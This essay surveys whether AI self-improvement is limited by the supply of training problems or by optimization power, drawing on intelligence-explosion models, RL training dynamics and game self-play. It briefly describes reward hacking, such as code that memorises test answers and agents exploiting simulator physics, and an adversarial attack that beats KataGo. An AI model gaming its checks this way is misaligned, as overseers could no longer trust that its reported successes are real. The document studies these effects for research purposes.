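# Is AI self-improvement limited by the supply of problems or by optimization power?

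## The question and its terms

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which gains in an artificial intelligence (AI) system raise its ability to produce further gains. For example, a model that writes good code can help its developers train a successor that writes better code, which can then help train the next model. This process could slow or stall if it runs short of something it needs. One candidate is optimization power, the effort that goes into solving given problems, which consists of computing power, learning algorithms and skilled labor, human or AI. Another is the supply of problems to learn from. A system that can already do everything its developers ask of it in training has nothing more to learn from that training, however much computing power they add.

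*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the point with a board game for one person. The player places black stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is to line the edge of the board. A player who learns by trial and error will eventually find it, and after that more practice teaches nothing. If an opponent places a white stone after every black one, black has to work around the white stones and white responds. The game is then Go, which people have studied for millennia without exhausting it.

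Leibo and colleagues generalize from this, claiming that the environments a learner encounters limit how capable it can become. At the time, research groups were training agents (programs that act in an environment) on mazes, foraging and tests borrowed from psychology, all in simulated 3D worlds that people had to design and build. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting shortage the "problem problem", the engineering problem of generating large numbers of interesting environments for research.

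The claim has a weak form and a strong one. The weak form, that practice on a task cannot teach more than the task has to teach, is close to a truism. The strong form is that environments run out before computing power or good learning algorithms do. Whether that is true depends on their relative costs, which can change from one decade to the next. The Go example doesn't settle it. The one-player game is a poor environment mainly because its best solution is so easy to find. Having only one player matters less than the example suggests, since proving theorems is also a game one can play alone, and mathematicians have not run out of theorems to prove.

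### Effort divided by resistance

Most writing on recursive self-improvement starts from an argument the mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965. He argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Later definitions vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that some are loose enough to cover almost any technology, while others require AI to have fully automated its own improvement. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) also counts partial loops, such as a model that creates better training data for the next one, and says this is plausibly happening already.

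The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), put the speed of the process into one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power in this formula is the effort that people or machines apply to making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. According to the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6*, Bostrom expected optimization power to grow, because success attracts investment and because, past a point he calls "crossover", most of the effort comes from the system itself. He thought recalcitrance would probably fall. He therefore considered a takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, more likely to take between minutes and years than decades.

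Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, writes the relation as dI/dt = O/R and works out two cases, which differ in whether R rises with intelligence. In both, the effort is O = aI + b, where b is the work outsiders do and aI is the work the system does on itself, which grows with its intelligence I. If R is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If R also rises with intelligence, say R = cI + d, the speed of improvement levels off at a/c, so intelligence eventually grows linearly, without an explosion.

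A shortage of problems would be included in R, the recalcitrance. For the solitary Go player, recalcitrance becomes infinite once the edge is full of stones. The equation still holds then, but we can't tell from it that the player needs an opponent and that a faster computer wouldn't help. Benthall partly breaks down the term. For a system that makes predictions by updating on evidence, he finds hard limits to how accurately it can calculate and how fast it can do so on given hardware. Data has no such limit, but the system can't gather it just by thinking. It has to interact with whatever it is trying to predict.

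Bostrom came close to this subject once, when he listed "content" among the possible sources of low recalcitrance. He suggested that a machine that reached human level might read the whole internet and gain a lot at once. A commenter on the reading-group guide asked why such a machine would not already have read most of it before reaching that level. Language models did learn from the internet's text early, and much of what they learn next has to come from somewhere else.

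Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what happens when an AI reinvests its gains in faster hardware or better algorithms, and whether each unit of improvement then produces less than one further unit, about one, or far more. He calls this ratio k, a letter borrowed from nuclear physics, where it stands for the number of new neutrons that each neutron in a pile produces. The process dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. He defines optimization power as the ability to steer the future toward outcomes that rank high in some preference ordering. The chess computer Deep Blue could steer a board toward winning positions, but its preference ordering came from the rules of chess, which people had invented long before.

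In that sense the older picture takes the problems as given, and some newer models do too. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines capability through the cost of completing a stable panel of tasks. This is reasonable because progress on a changing set of tasks is hard to measure. But a shortage of new tasks could enter such a model only indirectly, as a rise in what the paper calls frontier hardness, which is the falling productivity of direct efforts to improve the system.

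### What counts as a problem

A problem has three parts: a starting situation, a goal, and a check that distinguishes success from failure. In a small coding exercise, for example, the starting situation might be an empty Python function that will receive a list of words. The goal is to return the longest word, or the earliest of the longest if there is a tie. The check is a set of test lists for which the writer of the exercise already knows the right answer. Without the rule for ties, the problem would not be well-posed, because two programs could return different words and nobody could say which was wrong.

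Reinforcement learning (RL) turns such an exercise into training. The model writes, say, sixteen versions of the function. A program runs each version against the tests and gives it a reward of one if every test passes and zero otherwise. The training algorithm then adjusts the model to make it more likely to write text like the successful versions. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) credits this method with several recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics.

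The verifier is whatever checks the attempts. In the exercise it is the test suite; elsewhere it may be a proof checker, the rules of a game or another model acting as judge. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed. If four of the sixteen versions pass, the pass rate is 25 percent, and the algorithm can compare successes with failures. At zero or 100 percent it has nothing to compare, so this model learns little or nothing from the exercise, though a stronger or weaker one might. Difficulty therefore depends on the learner as well as the problem, and a stock of exercises that one model has used up can still be plentiful for another.

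Some verifiers are more reliable than others. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable, followed by tests and other feedback from running code, then judge models, and last a model's own confidence in its answer. Tests rank below proofs because a wrong program can pass them. For example, a function that simply stored the answers to the test lists would earn full reward.

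A model can also write the exercises. In *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, a model wrote programming puzzles with solutions, a Python interpreter filtered out those with incorrect solutions, and the model improved after training on the rest. An interpreter can't check whether a puzzle is worth solving.

### Exercises and research questions

People use the word "problems" for two different supplies, and arguments slide easily from one to the other.

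Nobody needs the function that the coding exercise produces, so the exercise is useful only for the change it makes in the model. Developers need such training exercises in bulk, each with a check that takes little enough compute to run on every attempt. A research question, such as whether a model would learn more from the same exercises in order of difficulty, is useful for its answer, which may lead to a better way of building models. One good research question can be worth more than a thousand mediocre ones, and checking the answer may take a long and expensive training run.

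A laboratory can have one shortage without the other. It might have software that generates endless coding exercises but not know which experiment to run next. Or it might have a long list of promising experiments but no exercises hard enough for its newest model. Each supply can help increase the other, because a model trained on better exercises may become a better researcher, and researchers look for better ways to make exercises, among other things. But evidence about one shortage is weak evidence about the other. The problem problem, as Leibo and colleagues define it, concerns environments for training and testing agents, so it falls under the supply of exercises.

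Chen and colleagues usefully distinguish judging whether a proposed line of research is sound from coming up with proposals or noticing that a question is no longer worth asking. Only the first looks like verification, and benchmarks for it exist. An AI system with an honest and accurate verifier could still keep getting better at answering a question that no longer matters.

### Doubling one input at a time

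An input is the bottleneck if doubling it, with the others held fixed, increases progress more than doubling any other input would. Economists use a finer version of the same idea, elasticity, which Cunningham and colleagues define as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed.

A toy calculation shows that one input can limit progress much more than the other. Suppose a laboratory has enough suitable problems to support 1 unit of progress a year if effort were unlimited, and enough effort to support 9 units if problems were unlimited. Suppose also that the two combine by the rule 1/progress = 1/problems + 1/effort, a form that Cunningham and colleagues use for two algorithms that both have to run. Progress is then 0.9 units a year. Doubling the effort raises it by about 5 percent, while doubling the problems raises it by about 82 percent.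 The bottleneck can change over time, however. If the supply of problems doubled four times and effort stayed the same, effort would become the tighter limit.

The rule assumes that neither input can substitute for the other, which is disputed. The test is also hard to apply. Doubling the computing power has a clear meaning, but doubling the problem supply has to mean providing twice as many new, well-posed and relevant problems at a suitable difficulty, since duplicates add nothing, and there is no agreed way to count such problems. The test also ignores price. If doubling the problem supply costs a hundred times more than doubling the computing power, a laboratory may sensibly buy computing power even when problems are the bottleneck.

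Problems are rarely listed as a separate bottleneck, perhaps because they are hard to count. Cunningham and colleagues discuss five possible bottlenecks: human labor, data, and computing power for experiments, for running models and for training them. Training exercises would presumably fall under data. Research questions would fall under labor, where the paper mentions that AI agents might lack "taste", meaning skill at choosing what to pursue.

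### Where the positions divide

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) argues that an agent in a closed system can master any capability if its feedback is informative and aligned with what its makers want, its experience is broad enough, and it has enough capacity and resources. These three conditions correspond roughly to verification, problem supply and computing power, and much of the disagreement is over which fails first.

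Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* that one bottleneck is the ability to tell in advance which tasks or data hold potential for future progress. On this view, a computer can generate endless tasks and still lack useful problems, because nearly all of the tasks lead to no progress. The AI researcher Shunyu Yao argues in *The Second Half* that attention will shift from solving problems to defining them, because a single RL recipe now works across software engineering, mathematics and much else. Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic about supply, suggesting that a shortage of good training data may be overcome fairly smoothly once models train on data from their own interactions, in simulation and in the real world.

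Others think the scarce input is the capacity to solve problems. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, from the research organization Forethought, examines whether automated researchers could keep progress accelerating on a fixed amount of hardware. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, reply in effect that this depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If testing ideas eventually requires large experiments, extra researchers will have to wait for computing power. Such models can represent a shortage of good problems only as ideas getting harder to find.

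The case for verification rests on Chen and colleagues' finding that self-improvement has gone furthest where checks are strongest, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are weak. This case overlaps with the case for problems, because under the three-part definition a goal without a check is not yet a well-posed problem. The two views differ on the remedy. Goals such as writing a good novel or a sound research plan are already plentiful, so someone who blames verification would build better checks for them before inventing new goals.

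There may also be no single input that limits progress for long, because each produces the other. Leibo and colleagues hold that life solved its own "problem problem" this way, since every species' innovations change the environment to which others must adapt. Early photosynthesizers filled the air with oxygen, which made possible the organisms that depend on it. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), competing agents kept creating new tasks for one another, and AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. If effort also produces problems, the marginal test understates the value of effort, because it holds fixed a supply of problems that would have grown. But the new problems may not be worth having, as Leibo and colleagues warn. Two rock-paper-scissors players can force each other to change strategy forever without learning anything after the first few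 rounds.

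## How training uses up its problems, and what a closed loop can add

Training problems become less useful as the model learns to solve them. How quickly this happens depends on how training turns successes and failures into changes in the model. Many recent systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model makes a group of attempts at one problem, often eight, and each attempt gets a reward of one for success or zero for failure. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the successful text more likely and the failed text less likely.

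If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero, yet the attempts take as much compute as any others. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026) point out in *Follow the Mixed Groups* that in web-search tasks, the model has already run its searches and fetched its pages by the time the group turns out to be useless.

The same thing happens with proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm that compares each attempt with a learned prediction of the reward instead of with the rest of a group, as GRPO does. Once that prediction is accurate, the model learns almost nothing from another success on a problem it always solves, because the reward matches the prediction.

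### The chance of a mixed result

Let p be the chance that one attempt at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all k of them succeed with probability p^k and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of a mixed result, with at least one success and one failure, is what remains:

chance of a mixed result = 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

With eight attempts this comes to 0.992 at a pass rate of 0.5, 0.570 at 0.1 or 0.9, and only 0.077 at 0.01 or 0.99. *PATS*, a paper on training agents with hints, proves that the maximum is at exactly one half. But the curve is very flat around that maximum. Duncun and colleagues calculate that with eight attempts the chance stays above one half for pass rates from about 0.08 to 0.92. So a problem can be fairly easy or fairly hard and still be useful, as long as the model doesn't nearly always solve it or nearly always fail.

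Suppose the model attempts each of 10,000 problems eight times before training and eight times after. The pass rates in this example are invented.

| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed result | Problems before | Expected mixed results before | Problems after | Expected mixed results after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.077 | 2,000 | 155 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.570 | 3,000 | 1,709 | 1,000 | 570 |
| 0.50 | 0.992 | 3,000 | 2,977 | 0 | 0 |
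| 0.90 | 0.570 | 2,000 | 1,139 | 2,000 | 1,139 |
| 0.99 | 0.077 | 0 | 0 | 7,000 | 541 |
| Total | | 10,000 | about 5,980 | 10,000 | about 2,250 |

The average pass rate has risen from 36 to 88 percent, as the developers wanted. But with the same number of attempts, fewer than half as many problems in the stock now provide a training signal.

Real training runs look similar. In *Composition-RL*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 12,000 competition mathematics problems. The share of problems the model solved in all eight attempts rose from near zero to more than half within the first 50 training steps, then settled at around 75 percent. That left roughly 2,400 useful problems, because most of the others had become too easy and the model always failed about 5 percent of the full set.

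The formula is an idealization. Attempts that all read the same web page, for example, tend to succeed or fail together, so mixed results are rarer than the formula predicts. A mixed result also doesn't guarantee that the model learns. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) compares groups of problems by how the model's rewards changed over training. The problems the model failed to learn still gave a usable signal in an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 3.13 for those it learned.

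### Stretching a used stock

Making more attempts per problem would only partly remedy this. With 64 attempts instead of eight, the trained model in the example would produce about 6,320 mixed results instead of 2,250, but each would take about 101 attempts instead of 36. Many would also consist of 63 successes and one failure, which leaves little to compare. The average variance of the rewards within a group is p(1 − p)(k − 1)/k, where p is the pass rate and k is the number of attempts. At a pass rate of 0.99, going from eight attempts to 64 raises the variance only from 0.0087 to 0.0097, whereas at a pass rate of 0.5 it is 0.22 with eight attempts.

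Extra attempts are worth more on hard problems, where one success can show the model something it hardly ever does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) emphasizes that a problem can look impossible in training when it isn't. At a pass rate of 1 percent, the model has a 92 percent chance of failing all eight attempts, but the same chance of succeeding at least once in 256.

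If a model's pass rate on a problem is exactly zero, more attempts don't help. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with pass rates at or near zero the "dead zone". With ordinary GRPO training, the model solved only about 35 percent of the paper's hard problems within sixteen attempts. Giving the model the first part of a worked solution made a substantial fraction of the rest learnable. This method requires an existing worked solution, so it doesn't help with problems that nobody has solved.

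Developers can also filter out used-up problems. The standard method, dynamic sampling, discards every group without a mixed result and draws more problems until the batch is full. In the example, a batch of 128 mixed groups would take about 214 problems before training and about 569 after. The extra sampling matters because generating attempts is the slowest part of training. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements that put it at 70 to more than 90 percent of training time, although the paper's own measurements range from 49 to 58 percent.

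A sampler can save computation by predicting which problems will give mixed results before attempting them. Duncun and colleagues keep a running estimate of each problem's pass rate. After eight failures and no success, the estimate is 5.6 percent, and further failures lower it, so the sampler can distinguish a problem that failed once from one that has failed a hundred times. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 3.4 and 2.9 points over plain GRPO on two models, and on the first it took 29.6 percent fewer attempts than dynamic sampling. *ReNCE* (2026) trains only on problems where at least half the attempts fail, and permanently removes any problem with a pass rate above 80 percent. Gholipour and colleagues caution that permanent removal also changes the mix of problems the model trains on.

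Filters like these save computing power, but they don't add any problems. A perfect filter in the example would select the 3,000 problems with pass rates of 0.1 and 0.9, and training would eventually use those up too, probably sooner than with random sampling.

Other researchers reuse problems that the model already solves every time. Xu and colleagues chain two problems together by replacing a number in the second with an unknown. They define the unknown using the answer to the first, for instance as 6 less than that answer, so the model has to solve both. Chaining cut the share of problems that one small model always solved from 81.5 to 41.4 percent. A 4-billion-parameter model averaged 30.3 across six benchmarks after training on 12,000 chained problems, compared with 28.1 after training on the original 12,000. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the averages were 40.7 with chained problems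 and 29.2 with the originals.

In principle, 12,000 problems give about 144 million ordered pairs, but I would not count these as 144 million new problems. A pair mostly exercises the skills its two parts already exercised, plus the skill of carrying the result of the first into the second.

In *Save Your Saturated Data*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained only on problems that the starting model had solved eight times out of eight. Even plain GRPO gained 0.8 points on average with a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 3.0 points with a 4-billion-parameter one, presumably because a model that solves a problem eight times in a row can still fail on the ninth try. The best fix was to have the model write two deliberately wrong solutions for each group, which added about 2.5 more points for both models. Adding imaginary zero rewards to the group made the scores nonzero but left the larger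 model worse off than plain GRPO, because that model needed actual mistakes to compare with the successes.

### A closed system that proves theorems

All of these methods get more use out of problems that came from people. A model that writes its own problems might not need that supply. Schaul considers the purest case, a closed system that takes in nothing from outside once it is running. The agent in this system learns partly from its own output. An outside observer judges whether the agent is improving but can't send that judgment into the system, so the agent has to learn from an internal proxy for what the observer wants.

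His first condition, feedback, requires this stand-in to agree with the observer's wishes, to keep agreeing as the agent changes, and to be frequent and clear enough to learn from. The agent can't correct errors in the feedback itself. The second condition, coverage, requires the agent's experience to keep including everything the observer cares about. Good feedback doesn't ensure this, because a critic that would always rank the best answer first is no help if the agent never produces that answer. Schaul sets aside the third condition, scale, because computing power keeps growing, so his long-run conclusions already assume that optimization power isn't the bottleneck.

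His example is a system that proves theorems. It contains the agent, a proof checker such as Lean, a collection C of theorems and conjectures, and a second collection L that starts empty. The agent earns a point for each new verified proof of a statement in C. It can also write its own statements and store them in L as lemmas, intermediate results for use in later proofs. Over time it learns to write reusable lemmas and proves more and more of C. The observer stops the system when it produces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed.

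The system does generate new problems, but it earns points only for statements in C, which somebody supplied at the start, so a lemma is useful only if it helps with one of those statements. If C is too easy, or too far from the Riemann hypothesis, the agent can run out of rewards long before the observer is satisfied. Schaul notes that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. Outside such fields, he wrote in 2024, no existing way of training language models had good enough feedback for a closed system. His essay, which reports no experiments, proposes having the agent play many narrow language games, each with its own scoring rule, while a critic selects among them.

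The observer's proof has since been found, though not by a closed system. On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day. Alpöge says he steered the search, starting with an easier version of the setting and moving to one in which he might combine two ideas (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). Claude made an important suggestion near the end. So Lean provided the kind of feedback Schaul had in mind, but a person provided some of the coverage, in the sense of knowing where to look. One case can't settle whether a closed system might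 have found a proof too.

### Information that a loop can't make

There is a short mathematical argument that a closed loop can't add anything. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, write X for the capability the model is trying to acquire and P for its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each round the model generates data from P and some random noise, and training turns P and the data into new parameters. The argument uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, processing a quantity can't increase its mutual information with something else. Therefore

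information about X in the new parameters ≤ information about X in the old parameters

and the same limit applies to the generated data.

Suppose X is a secret code of ten binary digits, and the model's parameters contain the first six. The model can generate a million guesses at the whole code and train on all of them. The last four digits of each guess are noise, so after training the parameters still contain only the first six digits of the code.

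The argument holds for any training algorithm, but it assumes that generation and training use no signal about X beyond what is in the parameters, and that the noise is independent of X. Wang and colleagues note that outside data and checking answers against the truth both break the first assumption. For example, telling the model whether its guess at the seventh digit is right gives it one bit of information.

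The amount of information a verdict adds depends on the pass rate. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and only when the pass rate is 0.5. The limit falls to about 0.08 bits at a pass rate of 0.01 or 0.99, and to zero at a pass rate of zero or one. A verifier therefore adds almost no information on the same problems that give GRPO no signal, so even a loop with a perfect verifier needs a supply of problems it can solve sometimes but not always.

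The inequality also leaves out the computation needed to use information, and this gap matters more for mathematics, programming and games. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, so in this sense anyone who knows the rules has all the information about good play, but knowing them isn't enough to play well. A closed loop can't learn a fact about the world that its parameters don't contain, such as the result of an unpublished drug trial, but it may be able to work out consequences of what they do contain. A proof checker mostly helps with working out consequences, since it has few rules and the effort goes into applying them.

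### Knowledge that a loop can make usable

*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses epiplexity, a measure that takes limited computation into account, as a proxy for learnable information. A text can be compressed in two parts, a model of its patterns and whatever that model fails to predict. Epiplexity is the length of the model that makes the two parts shortest in total, among all the models that fit within a learner's limits on size and computing time. The part this model fails to predict looks random to the learner. A million repetitions of "ab" have almost no epiplexity because a tiny model captures them, and a million coin flips have almost none because no model helps predict them. Useful training data lies between these extremes, and exactly where depends on the learner.

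On this measure, computation can create something to learn. Multiplying two prime numbers is much faster than recovering them from their product. A model that can multiply can therefore write any number of factoring exercises with answers, using no outside facts, and practicing on them may teach it methods it couldn't use before. If the primes are too large, however, the product might as well be random to the model, so its pass rate is zero and it learns nothing. Liu and colleagues cite a formal result about functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Assuming such functions exist, the result shows a gap in difficulty between the two directions, but it doesn't show that training can close the gap.

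Liu and colleagues' experiments are small. They used three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program from examples of inputs and outputs. To estimate epiplexity, they added up how much worse a model predicted each piece of text when first trained on it than after training. The estimates were much higher for writing programs than for the other two tasks, and higher for data from stronger task-writing models. They rose with solver size up to a point and then fell, which Liu and colleagues attribute to memorization. In a second experiment, they ran self-play for several rounds. The learnable information fluctuated wildly instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the tasks collapsed into a few patterns. They caution that the measure is new and not widely validated, and that a text can have plenty of learnable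 structure that doesn't help with the task at hand.

Wang and colleagues measure something simpler, which they call learnable information gain. After each round, they fit a small language model to that round's problems and solutions, then check how much worse it predicts the next round's text than the text it was fitted to. If the difference is near zero, the new round contains little that the previous one didn't. This measures novelty, so gibberish would score well. A loop that alternated between algebra and geometry would also seem new every time, because the measure compares each round only with the one before it.

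The gain was still a useful warning in practice. In a 15-round run with Qwen3-4B-Base, it reached zero at round three. The share of test problems solved at the first attempt peaked at 43 percent in round four and fell to 29 percent by round 15. The share solved at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75 to 56 percent, and the model found about half as many distinct correct solutions per problem. With this method and five other self-training methods, accuracy rose, leveled off and then declined. Each time, the gain fell below a preset threshold one to four rounds before the peak. Stopping training at that point gave an average accuracy of 46.3 percent across the six methods, compared with 39.0 percent without early stopping.

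The decline doesn't clearly confirm the data-processing argument, because the inequality allows a loop to lose information but doesn't imply that it will. The 15-round run also checked answers against known correct ones, which is one of the exceptions to the argument. A better test is the version that counted answers as correct when they matched the model's own majority vote. With the stopping rule and extra weight on novel examples, that version raised the same model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 53.6 percent. If the inequality applies there, the information behind that 11-point gain was already in the parameters, and the loop made it usable. Adding outside problems after the loop had stopped raised the average by another 2.1 points.

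Access to outside material doesn't guarantee that a loop will keep producing useful problems. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-play system that uses three copies of a model. One reads Wikipedia articles and writes open-ended tasks about them. A second, the solver, tries to answer by searching, without being shown the article. The third, which never changes, writes the marking criteria and grades the answers. The task writer's reward is highest when the solver scores about half marks, and only tasks with average scores between 0.2 and 0.8 go into the solver's training. Over three rounds, one 7-billion-parameter model's average across eight benchmarks rose from 24.4 to 34.8, slightly above the 33.4 it reached by training on about 9,000 prompts selected by people. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the task writer, the solver improved only in the first round,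 although the system had the same articles.

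## Opponents as a source of problems: self-play in games

Kwan and colleagues had to keep training a task writer so that its tasks stayed useful to the solver. In a two-player game, the opponent can supply useful problems instead. In self-play, a program plays against a copy of itself, and the rules determine when the game ends and who won. Training updates both together, so the opponent learns to avoid traps that used to work, and the program has to find something better. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a learner challenging itself to correct its own errors by exploiting them.

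Self-play also keeps the difficulty matched to the player's skill. Leaving aside draws and the advantage of moving first, two equal players each win half their games, whether they are beginners or champions. Self-play therefore stays near the most informative pass rate without anyone having to estimate difficulty. But it can stop producing useful games. Perfect play in chess probably leads to a draw, so two perfect players would draw every game and learn nothing.

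### The historical record, from backgammon to AlphaZero

TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, was a small neural network that estimated the expected result of a backgammon position. After each dice roll, it scored every legal move and played the one with the highest score. Training then moved its estimate for the previous position toward its estimate for the new one, and at the end of the game toward the actual result.

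*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the first games, between two random players, often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human play. Within a few thousand games, the network had learned to hit exposed checkers and protect its own. After 200,000 games, a version given only the checker positions matched Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. Adding features designed by people made it stronger than any earlier backgammon program. Version 2.1, which trained on 1.5 million games according to the encyclopedia entry *TD-Gammon*, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point. After the program's analysis showed that another opening play was better, experts dropped one they had favored for 30 years.

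Tesauro attributed part of the program's success to the dice, which forced it into a wide variety of positions. He warned that without dice, a program playing itself might see only a narrow range of positions and learn "some horrible strategy that nevertheless gives self-consistent results." Researchers had already run into such problems with checkers and Go.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, learned Go starting from random play. Its network suggested moves and estimated who was winning. A search then looked ahead from the current position and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training made the network imitate the search and predict the winner, which improved the next search. Go has no dice, but random noise in the search provided some of the variety that dice provide in backgammon. The program played 4.9 million games in three days, according to the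 magazine Discover, and after 36 hours it overtook the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that it later beat that version by 100 games to 0.

AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to three games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues trained a separate network for each and tested it over 100 games against a leading program (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

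| Game | Training time | Self-play games | Test opponent | Wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28, 72, 0 |
| Shogi (Japanese chess) | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90, 2, 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero after three days | 60, 0, 40 |

Training took only hours because it used so much hardware. About 5,000 specialized chips played the games, while 64 chips of a newer generation trained the networks. Most of the chips were therefore generating experience, which in self-play means both problems and attempts to solve them. A laboratory that doubles its computing power can also double its supply of games, so problem supply and optimization power are hard to separate here, at least as long as the extra games contain something new.

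### Cycles and forgetting

A program that keeps beating its previous version may not be getting better overall. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays only its latest copy learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again. Each version beats the one before it, which looks like steady progress, but after three updates the program is back where it started.

Forgetting can produce the same loop in a richer game. A chess program that no longer encounters an old opening trap may forget how to answer it as training adjusts the network for other positions. A later opponent can then win with the trap again. But forgetting is not always harmful. Leibo and colleagues note that AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard sequences known to human experts and later dropped some of them for new variations, presumably because the new ones were better.

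The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. If the pool contains rock, paper and scissors players in equal numbers, every choice does equally well, so the program has no reason to keep switching. Mixing the three equally works as well as any other strategy, and no opponent can exploit it. The pool stops the cycle, but in a game this small it also ends the learning. Leibo and colleagues expect games with few strategies to settle this way, while chess and Go have so many that self-play seems to keep finding new ones.

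DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached Grandmaster level in the video game StarCraft II in 2019, trained in a league of this kind. The league kept past versions as opponents and included agents trained specifically to find weaknesses in the others. A league takes more computation than plain self-play because the program has to keep practicing against opponents it can already beat most of the time.

### Hide-and-seek

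*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* describes an OpenAI experiment in which one to three hiders played hide-and-seek against one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. The hiders had the first 40 percent of each game to prepare while the seekers stood still. After that, the hiders received a reward of 1 whenever all of them were out of sight and lost 1 whenever a seeker could see any of them. The seekers' rewards were the reverse, and neither team was rewarded for touching boxes.

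At first the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps, and the hiders needed only 10 million more to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there. The researchers expected the sequence to end at that point, but by 380 million games the seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulation let an agent push itself along even while standing on a box it was holding. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built.

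No seventh strategy appeared. The paper acknowledges that this environment allows only a limited range of strategies and that training would probably not go beyond these six. The hiders' reward was still falling after the last defense appeared, probably because small teams often had too little time to lock every box, so the hiders had not won either. A contest can therefore stop producing new kinds of problems even while it remains close.

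How far the sequence went depended on both computing power and the design of the world. In tests of how quickly agents reached the fourth strategy, the ramp defense, runs that used a quarter or less of the default amount of experience per training update never converged. When the researchers made the starting layouts less random, fewer strategies emerged. Agents needed more optimization power to reach the later problems, but the boxes, ramps and physics that people supplied limited how many problems could arise.

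The skills also transferred poorly. OpenAI gave the trained agents five new tasks in the same kind of world. They did slightly better than agents starting from scratch at remembering a location, locking boxes in a hidden order and placing boxes on marked sites. But even after hundreds of millions of games of hide-and-seek, they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, and ended up no better at it.

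### Positions that self-play misses

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned from self-play, using more than 15,000 GPU-days of computation. The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, using about 14 percent as much computation. The attacker won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. Even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the attacker won 72 percent of 50 games.

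The attacker plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its own chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often doesn't fall until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make the game hopeless.

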